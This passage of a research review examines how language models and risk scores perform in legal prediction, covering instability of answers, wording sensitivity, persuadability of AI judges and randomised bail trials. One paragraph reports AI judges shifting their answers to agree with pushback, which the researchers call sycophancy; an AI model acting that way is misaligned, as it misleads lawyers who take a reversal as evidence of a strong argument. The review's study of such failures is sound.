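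By contrast, the lawyers agreed more on cases that had divided the judges than on unanimous ones (0.34 against 0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled since, though the cases were only a few years old. Another possibility is that people can agree on which facts matter but disagree about what follows from them. In the example of the prisoner's letters, both sides would point to the security risk. The sample is too small to decide between these explanations.

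The words that most influenced the models' predictions matched either lawyer's markings with a kappa of only about 0.1. Models that were also given the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better but matched the lawyers' markings hardly any better. The lawyers agreed little with each other, so no model could have matched both closely, which limits how much these results count against the models.

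### A single answer from a language model

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that LLMs create another problem when they interpret legal terms. In "ambiguity collapse", the model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their legal example from an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked an LLM about the word's ordinary meaning, which assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Critics usually challenge the second assumption by showing that answers are unreliable, and different prompts did produce opposite answers here. Gur-Arieh and colleagues challenge the first. They argue that even perfectly consistent answers would obscure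 the fact that "landscaping" can mean changing how land looks or maintaining its natural features, and that the dispute depends on which meaning applies.

The researchers accept the objection that judges also have to pick one meaning, but reply that a judge gives public reasons that others can appeal against or distinguish in later cases, while a model's answer can look like a plain fact. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often the problem occurs. It also applies less directly to prediction. When a lawyer asks which meaning a court will adopt, there will be one answer, and a reply such as "70% likely to count as landscaping" can convey the uncertainty. The problem returns if the system gives only the label, because the lawyer learns nothing about the reading that might persuade different judges.

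### Predicting individual judges

If the law supports two answers, the result may depend on who decides. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested in October 2026 whether LLMs could predict the answers of individual US Supreme Court justices in 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. An LLM used each justice's earlier opinions to build a profile on 14 questions, such as whether the justice follows a law's text or its purpose. The model then received the facts, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile, without the justice's name, and predicted that justice's answer.

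Each case appears twice, once for the judge who wrote each opinion, and the two correct answers are opposite. Without a judge's profile, the two versions are identical, so accuracy must be 50%.

| Model | All opinions | Majority opinions | Dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 53.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 68.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.0% | 84.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2% | 81.5% | 48.8% |
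| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0% | 88.2% | 35.8% |
| Average of ten models | 61.7% | 82.9% | 40.6% |
| Average without a profile | 50.0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The profiles contain useful information about more than politics. Leaving out the question closest to the conservative–liberal divide reduced the average gain only from about 12 points to 10. However, other questions, such as the one on equality, may provide some of the same information.

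The scores are hard to interpret because the models may be recalling the cases from their training data. Without a profile, the models gave the Court's actual answer in 91% of cases, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to recall. Recalling the result could bias a model against predicting a dissent, so the scores could understate how well profiles would work on new cases. They could also overstate it if a model identified a justice from the profile and recalled that justice's vote. Testing on cases newer than the models' training data would settle the matter.

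Knowing the judge also improved predictions in a lower court. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) added the judge's identity to a model of 13,937 UK Employment Tribunal decisions. Predictions improved most for the most ambiguous and rarest outcomes. This fits the idea that the judge matters most where the facts and law leave the outcome open, but the data do not show how another judge would have decided the same claim.

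### Whether a system should abstain

Many researchers propose that a system should decline to answer hard cases and pass them to a person. The system needs a confidence score and a threshold below which it abstains. Two figures then describe its performance:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk, but only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested 80 combinations of model, training method and confidence score on Strasbourg cases. Using the model's highest probability as the confidence score worked worst. Running the model many times with random parts switched off and combining the results worked better, though it takes more computation. The largest model was the most accurate, but it was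 overconfident on the harder tasks, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right on rarely violated articles. Users therefore cannot assume that a more accurate model will be better at abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result outside law. The most accurate of the 15 recent LLMs they tested was not the best calibrated.

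Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested newer models on Strasbourg cases. On 200 cases, half of them violations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.21. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also built a system designed to abstain unless it could keep errors low. The full test of this system used 1,000 cases and a simple word-frequency model instead of the LLMs. The system answered 14% of cases and was right in 96.8% of those. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of all the cases.

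The system also passed 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person, but it passed on 86% of all cases, so choosing the same number of cases at random would have caught about 86% of the errors. For "no violation" cases, its error rate exceeded the promised limit in 46% of repeated trials, because there were too few such cases to set the threshold reliably. The limit is least dependable for applicants with weak cases, who most need a warning.

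Both Strasbourg studies count an answer as right if it matches the court's decision, so they do not show whether the systems abstain on cases that divide judges. The difficulty score in the split-vote study cannot show this either, because calculating it requires the correct answer. Such cases would be hard to detect even with a good signal, because split votes are so rare. If a detector found 70% of split pairs and wrongly flagged 20% of unanimous ones, only about one flag in five would be correct.

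A single threshold also cannot show why a case is hard. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, lets models answer "insufficient" or "conflicting" as well as true or false. The models could distinguish the first two answers fairly well, but they often answered true or false when they should not have. Legal researchers could use a similar design, with one answer for a missing fact and another for a legal question on which judges may differ.

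The distinction matters because lawyers need different help with the two kinds of case. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, points out that an abstention rate doesn't show what happens to the cases an agent passes to someone else. A lawyer who receives a case with a missing fact can ask the client for it, but can't look up the right answer to a case that would split a bench 4–3. For that case, the lawyer would be helped more by the arguments for both sides and, where the judges are known, some idea of which judges each argument is likely to persuade.

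## Experiments that put the same case to a language model repeatedly

A lawyer with a close case might ask an LLM which side should win, but the answer is less useful if the LLM would give the opposite one when asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often this happens, using 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one of three judges dissented.

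OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. The researchers then sent each question 20 times, in the same wording, to three leading models of 2024, with the temperature at 0. Each model reasoned step by step and named the party that should win.

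A model's stability on a question is the share of calls that return its most frequent answer. If 14 of 20 answers favor the employer and six favor the employee, stability is 70%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
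| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers report a margin of error of about one percentage point for the agreement figures and conclude that two models did slightly better than chance and Gemini did worse. They calculated that margin as if all 10,000 answers from a model were independent, but a model's 20 answers to the same question are mostly the same. A margin based on the 500 questions is closer to four points, so none of the three figures is clearly different from 50%.

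When asked the same question repeatedly, the three models mostly changed their answers on different questions. All three did so on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the law is unclear, and more likely reflects something about the particular model.

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the models sometimes answered that a restriction went further than necessary and sometimes that it did not. Someone who read only one of these answers could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite one.

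### Why answers vary at temperature 0

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the program picks the highest-scoring one. The same question should therefore produce the same text every time.

Rounding is one reason a language model may answer the same request differently. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Commercial services split a model's sums among many processors, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy each processor is. Two identical requests may also go to servers with different hardware.

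The differences are tiny, but they can decide which token comes next when two have almost the same score. If one run calls a restriction "narrow" and another calls it "broad", the rest of each analysis may follow from that word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer these only as possible causes, because the companies don't disclose how their services work.

The study also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, so it chooses its words partly at random. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points), which is probably lower than GPT-4o's rate at temperature 0. This may be because o1's longer reasoning can reach the same conclusion by different routes, but the researchers could not test this.

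### What the number of calls does to the count

Whether a question counts as unstable depends on how many times someone asks it. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, the chance of seeing both answers in n independent calls is:

P(both answers appear) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of the usual answer | Both appear in 5 calls | In 20 calls | In 100 calls | Two calls disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
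| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 2% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 10% |
| 70% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% | 42% |

A question on which the model gives the same answer 95% of the time would look stable in more than a third of 20-call tests but almost never in 100-call tests. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions with stability just below 100%, so their counts of unstable questions would probably have been much lower with five calls. For a user who asks once, the last column is more informative because it does not depend on the number of calls. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of calls that give the more common answer.

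Calling a model 20 times and taking the majority answer makes the result more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine in ten questions, yet it agreed with the court about half the time. The share of calls that favour one side is also not a calibrated estimate of that side's chance of winning.

### Newer models

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the 500-question test on the models of late 2026. Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran the closest equivalent as part of a larger experiment in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They gave 20 model set-ups the facts and central legal question of 15 split appeal decisions, without any arguments, and calculated how often each set-up gave its most common answer for the case. At their higher reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time,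 GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. Two small models were far less consistent. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning gave its most common answer 72% of the time, and Mistral's Magistral Small 71%.

These are average stabilities, so they can't be compared with the 10.6% for Claude 3.5, which is a share of questions. Every figure is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 calls per model, or six or seven per case. That is too few to detect rare changes. Still, the problem clearly persists in newer models on cases of this kind.

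The same product can also answer the same question differently a few months later, as its maker updates it. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Carissa Chen, an economics and law student, found such changes when she put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Irrelevant additions, such as a sentence calling red the best colour in the world, also affected the answers.

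### Changing the wording of the question

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by its "ordinary meaning", which is how an ordinary English speaker would understand it. The dispute over whether a trampoline counts as landscaping depended on ordinary meaning. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested whether models answer such questions consistently. They invented 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device in a car is a car "accessory", and asked about each in nine ways. In the simplest version, they asked whether the policy covers the customer, yes or no. In others, they reversed the options, added "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

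The study tested 15 models on 138 disputes, giving 2,070 combinations. The model reached the same conclusion on all nine forms in only nine of these combinations. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did so in five disputes, though it reached the same conclusion on at least seven forms in 125 of the 138.

The result of nine out of 2,070 is less alarming than it sounds, because the forms of the question differ greatly in difficulty. When asked whether they *disagreed* that the customer was covered, models departed from their own majority answer in 61% of combinations, compared with 9% for the plain question. A model that always answers "yes" would also appear inconsistent whenever a question reverses the meaning of "yes". Several models came close to always answering "yes", and three each gave the same answer to the plain question in all 138 disputes. The experiment shows that those models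 did not respond to the content of the question, which is a different fault from being sensitive to its wording.

The choice of models also limits the findings. Apart from GPT-4, they were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2 from 2019, and about half had not been trained to follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the claim that training on huge amounts of text is enough to learn ordinary meaning. The researchers scored the first token of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a reasoning model from 2026 would perform.

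The researchers compared GPT-4's answers with those of more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 per dispute. GPT-4's probabilities on the plain form predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, but the researchers had set the cut-off using those same human answers. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61%. The participants did not answer all nine forms, so it is unknown how often people would have contradicted themselves when asked "do you disagree that he is not covered?"

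Purushothama and colleagues also describe an experiment by the legal scholar Choi, who took five disputes about contract wording and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. Choi found that answers varied considerably with the wording, across different models, training methods and ways of extracting the answer. Earlier work on the same disputes, which used 20 paraphrases, was more optimistic. Paraphrasing is closer to real use, since a lawyer is more likely to rephrase a question than to negate it twice. But five disputes are too few to show how common the problem is.

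Some sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six general benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Simple scoring programs can mark a correct answer as wrong because it uses a synonym or paraphrase. When the researchers had another LLM judge the answers by their meaning, the differences between templates shrank substantially. Scoring is a less plausible explanation when a model answers "covered" to one form of a question and "not covered" to another, because those answers contradict each other.

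A party can also exploit a model's sensitivity to wording by trying different prompts in private and showing the court only the one that gave the reading of "landscaping" it wanted. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping".

### Changing the advocate

Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, tested how far an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case. They took five split decisions each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, half for each side. In each of 24,000 trials, one of 20 AI judge set-ups read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and decided who should win.

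Because each advocate argued for either side at random, a judge that ignored the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. The researchers defined persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from that half:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates, and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, persuadability is 0.25.

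The table converts the scores back into win rates for six of the judges. The last two columns come from follow-up tests that used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. One test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The other gave the judge a single argument against the answer it had reached when given no arguments.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average over all pairs | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
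|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

All 20 judges sided with the stronger advocates more often than chance would explain. The averages slightly overstate the effect because the measure counts any departure from 50%, in either direction. With roughly 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still appear to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. The results also come from 15 cases, and other cases could give different results.

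A low score is not always good. GPT-5 nano's score makes it seem the hardest model to persuade, but its decision changed in 58% of trials when the order of the arguments was reversed, about as often as if it had tossed a coin. When it saw only one argument, it usually sided with that argument. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably could not distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker. The three large models at the top of the table also have low scores, but they rarely sided with an argument just because it was the only one they saw, so their decisions seem to reflect an assessment of the case.

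Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its answers, but 55% when the prompt also contained its own earlier answer. All four Claude set-ups showed this pattern, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. A lawyer who asks for an opinion and then argues back could easily mistake a reversal for a sign that the argument is strong.

Suttle and Lillis also conclude that the order of the arguments has a large effect beyond the usual instability. For some models this is doubtful. If a model gives its usual answer in 92% of calls, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did without arguments, two identical calls will disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how the unusual answers are spread across the cases. Reversing the order changed Gemini's result in 11% of trials, which may be only the usual instability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same calculation gives 3% to 6%, well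 below the 18% observed, so the order probably did matter. Sending the original two-argument prompt twice, without changing the order, would have been a better control.

### When an argument should change the result

Suttle and Lillis accept that a fair hearing requires a judge who can be persuaded by either side, but add that the judge must still reach their own decision rather than simply favour the better speaker. They chose cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, so they could not check whether persuasion moved the models towards or away from a right answer.

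A judge should be more likely to agree with an advocate who points out a statutory exception that the other missed, but not with one who makes the same point in better prose. To separate the effect of legal content from that of writing quality, the researchers had an advocate model argue against itself, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. Legal content seems to have some effect, since the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons. Its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, though only one difference was statistically significant by itself.

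Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and, like the AI judges, rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, while the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may have been responding to features that lawyers do not value, although the graduates are an unreliable standard because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

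It is a fault if the order of the arguments changes a model's decision, because no view of judging makes that order relevant to who should win. Liu and colleagues found a similar fault in the models they tested, which favoured the party whose evidence came last.

In *Judge Dread?* (2026), Suttle argues that if the better advocate wins regardless of the merits, access to justice is unequal, because whoever can pay for a better lawyer or a better model has the advantage. Human courts have this problem too, and Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether the models are more or less persuadable than judges, since finding out would require experiments on judges.

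The same gap affects prediction. A system that forecasts a judgment from the parties' briefs should give good advocacy the same weight as the court does. If skilled lawyers win 55% of evenly balanced appeals and the model predicts they will win 70%, its forecasts will be too optimistic for clients with good lawyers and too pessimistic for everyone else.

### Precedent and sympathy

Other experiments give models and judges the same invented case. *Judge AI* (2025), by Posner and Saran of the University of Chicago Law School, tests GPT-4o with an experiment that earlier researchers ran on 31 US federal judges. The case is an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. Its four versions vary whether the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent.

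The judges responded to sympathy but not detectably to precedent. GPT-4o, like the law students in the original experiment, responded to precedent but not detectably to sympathy. Best of AI's news summary *AI Judges Follow The Law, Human Judges Follow Their Hearts, Study Reveals* (2025) reports that GPT-4o followed precedent more than 90% of the time and the students 85%. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges had little success.

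The result for the human judges is imprecise because there were only 31 of them, about 15 in each of the two conditions. With groups that small, a difference of less than roughly 35 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the judges may have given precedent some weight that the experiment was too small to detect.

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, a passenger is hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court must decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 always gave the answer the researchers considered legally correct, while the judges sometimes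 gave a different one. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A score of 100% is easiest to interpret under the fixed rule. Under a standard, the judge weighs several considerations, so a judge who departs from the researchers' answer may have weighed them differently rather than made a mistake. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture, Posner cautions that law students, like the models, apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. He suggests that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges give legal reasons for their decisions but not always their real motives.

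*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found the same rigidity on a larger scale. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. When told to follow one of these, the models largely ignored the other. Giving the models precedents had little effect, unlike in the war crimes case, perhaps because they were already following the rule.

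In one variation, they asked the models to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. The models became somewhat less formalistic but remained far more rigid than people. If real judges give some weight to sympathy, a model that gives it none will mispredict some of their decisions, however well it applies the law. A prompt about which party *should* prevail, like the one Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, may make these errors more common.

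### Which judges to compare a model with

Comparing the spread of 20 GPT-4o answers with the spread of answers from 61 different federal judges will almost always make the model look consistent, because calling the model 20 times is like asking one judge the same question 20 times. The difference is weak evidence of whether any individual judge is erratic.

Disagreement between models is a closer match for disagreement between judges. On the 500 split appeals, pairs of models agreed 70% to 79% of the time, while two judges picked at random from a panel that divided 2 to 1 would agree only a third of the time. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose these cases because the judges had split, so judges would agree far more often on ordinary appeals. The models may also have agreed partly because o1's summaries made one side sound stronger.

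The human equivalent of putting the same case to a model repeatedly would be asking one judge to decide it several times, which is hard to arrange because judges remember their cases. Studies of whether rulings vary with things that should not matter offer indirect evidence of how consistent judges are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which favourable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and more common again after judges' meal breaks, though other researchers replied that it had overlooked relevant factors. Another study found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

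*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. The study therefore suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

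Closeness to the average is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose judges' sentences for a crime average eight years and typically differ from that average by two years. A model that always gives nine years is closer to the average than the typical judge, but it adds a year to every sentence, while the judges' deviations cancel out across defendants. If many courts relied on the same model, its error would shift all their sentences in the same direction, and repeating the query would not reveal it.

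Consistency still matters. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite a Virginia judge whom the state's highest court removed from office for settling a child custody question with a coin toss. An appeal court can recognise a coin toss as misconduct, but the role of chance in an unstable model's decision would show only if the model were run again on the same case, because it gives a reasoned opinion each time. Posner would prefer that people decide the closest cases, even arbitrarily: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

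## Trials in which judges are shown a risk score

A judge can follow a computer's prediction, ignore it, or override it in selected cases, so the tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine how it affects court decisions.

Suppose a tool recommends the right decision in 70 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides it in 30. If there are only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects an error and overriding a right one creates an error. If the judge chooses the 30 cases no better than chance, about nine overrides correct an error and 21 create one, so 58 decisions are right. If 20 overrides correct an error and the other 10 create one, 80 decisions are right, although the tool's accuracy is the same.

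Researchers have measured this kind of effect most thoroughly for risk scores in American criminal courts. Judges use these scores when setting bail or choosing a sentence. The scores predict a defendant's conduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, rather than the court's judgment.

Simulations had suggested large benefits. *Man and machine* describes one by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model replaced judges' decisions about whom to release before trial. The model could have reduced the crime rate, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. In practice, however, judges can disregard a model's recommendations.

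### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age, criminal record and current charge to score the risks that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The main choice is between cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released, and a "signature bond", which is a promise to return to court.

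The trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) randomised cases rather than judges. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record if the case number ended in an even digit. Otherwise the judge decided without the printout. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job or family.

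The early analyses cover 1,891 first arrests. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendation, using counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
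| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail imposed, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the PSA changed which defendants had to pay bail but had little effect on how many did. Even after seeing it, the judge imposed cash bail in only about half the cases where the PSA recommended it.

Most of the 75.5% match would have occurred anyway, since when judges did not see the PSA, their decisions still matched its recommendation 70% of the time. (*Man and machine* mistakenly reports the 70% as the match for judges who saw the PSA.) If seeing the PSA only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed the judge's decision in about 19% of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 6% to 32%.

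That share could also depend on how researchers run a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's willingness to follow a score as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases come with a score. For instance, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases might start to apply the scores' logic to the other half, which would hide some of the effect. Imai and colleagues checked whether one case influenced the next and found no sign that this was a problem.

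### Errors that nobody can observe

To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, researchers need to count two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who go on to offend, and cash bail for people who would not have offended on a signature bond. They can count only the first kind, because nobody knows what a person held on cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

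Randomisation offers a way round it. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be imposing needless cash bail on correspondingly fewer:

change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds for people who do not offend)

The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works.

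| Share of all cases | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail, conduct on a signature bond unknown | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by about one percentage point. Signature bonds not followed by one rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail fell by the same amount. Total errors therefore fell by a little under two points, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for differences between defendants and found no significant improvement. The data make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

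No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, and in some cases the judge imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond. The PSA's own performance is therefore known only within a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues still showed that following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, particularly for non-white defendants. They calculated that the judge alone is the better choice if one needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't favour either.

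The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, the information the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge. No judge saw its answers, so this part of the study compares an LLM with judges but does not test it as an adviser.

### The final results

The full trial confirmed that the PSA influenced decisions without improving outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest change for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime. With the PSA available, 45% of them received a signature bond, compared with 58% without it. An increase in bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. The prosecution and defence could also see the PSA, so some of its influence may have come through the lawyers' arguments.

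Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. In the early data, women received signature bonds slightly more often when the judge saw the PSA, and men slightly less often, but Imai and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive.

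Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail decisions may also make little difference to conduct, since the researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one decision but not under another. If so, even a perfect score could have stopped at most about one defendant in 20 from misbehaving.

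### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using a risk score in sentencing in the early 2000s. People convicted of non-violent felonies who scored below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Offenders just below the cut-off are very similar to those just above it, so a sharp difference between their sentences is probably due to the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that offenders just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

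Compared with sentencing before its introduction, the tool had little overall effect on imprisonment for non-violent offenders, because longer terms for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the tool had helped judges imprison the riskier people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

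How judges treated young defendants explains much of the result. Young defendants get higher risk scores because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how much sentences rose for young defendants relative to older ones.

| | Chance of imprisonment | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened after Virginia adopted the tool | +4 percentage points | +12% |
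| Simulation in which judges follow every recommendation | +15 percentage points | +53% |

A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. An analyst who counted only reoffending would class many of these overrides as mistakes.

Judges were also more likely to override high scores to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparity, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Disparity did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence. These estimates come from the 2019 working paper. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

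### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky provides evidence on whether judges respond to a prediction or to the recommendation attached to it. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, the state has scored defendants since 1976. In June 2011 it added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a certain score.

The economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of that score, before and after the change. The recommendation raised the use of bail without money by 50%. Kentucky was already scoring defendants, so better information about risk is unlikely to explain the increase. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could point to official advice. Judges may also have set bail without money more often because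 they took the recommendation as a sign of what the state expected of them.

Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A tool can therefore widen a racial gap even if it makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score, because judges follow its advice more often for one group. Comparing the tool's error rates between groups, as in the COMPAS dispute, would not reveal this effect.

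### Over-reliance and selective override

*Man and machine* finds no sign in the research on risk scores of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice without checking it, which lawyers often worry about. In one laboratory study it describes, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice predicted more accurately than those without it but did worse than the algorithm alone.

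Judges in the court studies also overrode recommendations often, but this does not prove that they overrode the right ones. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that judges could tell which recommendations were wrong. A judge might reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next, and the overall rate of agreement would not reveal either mistake.

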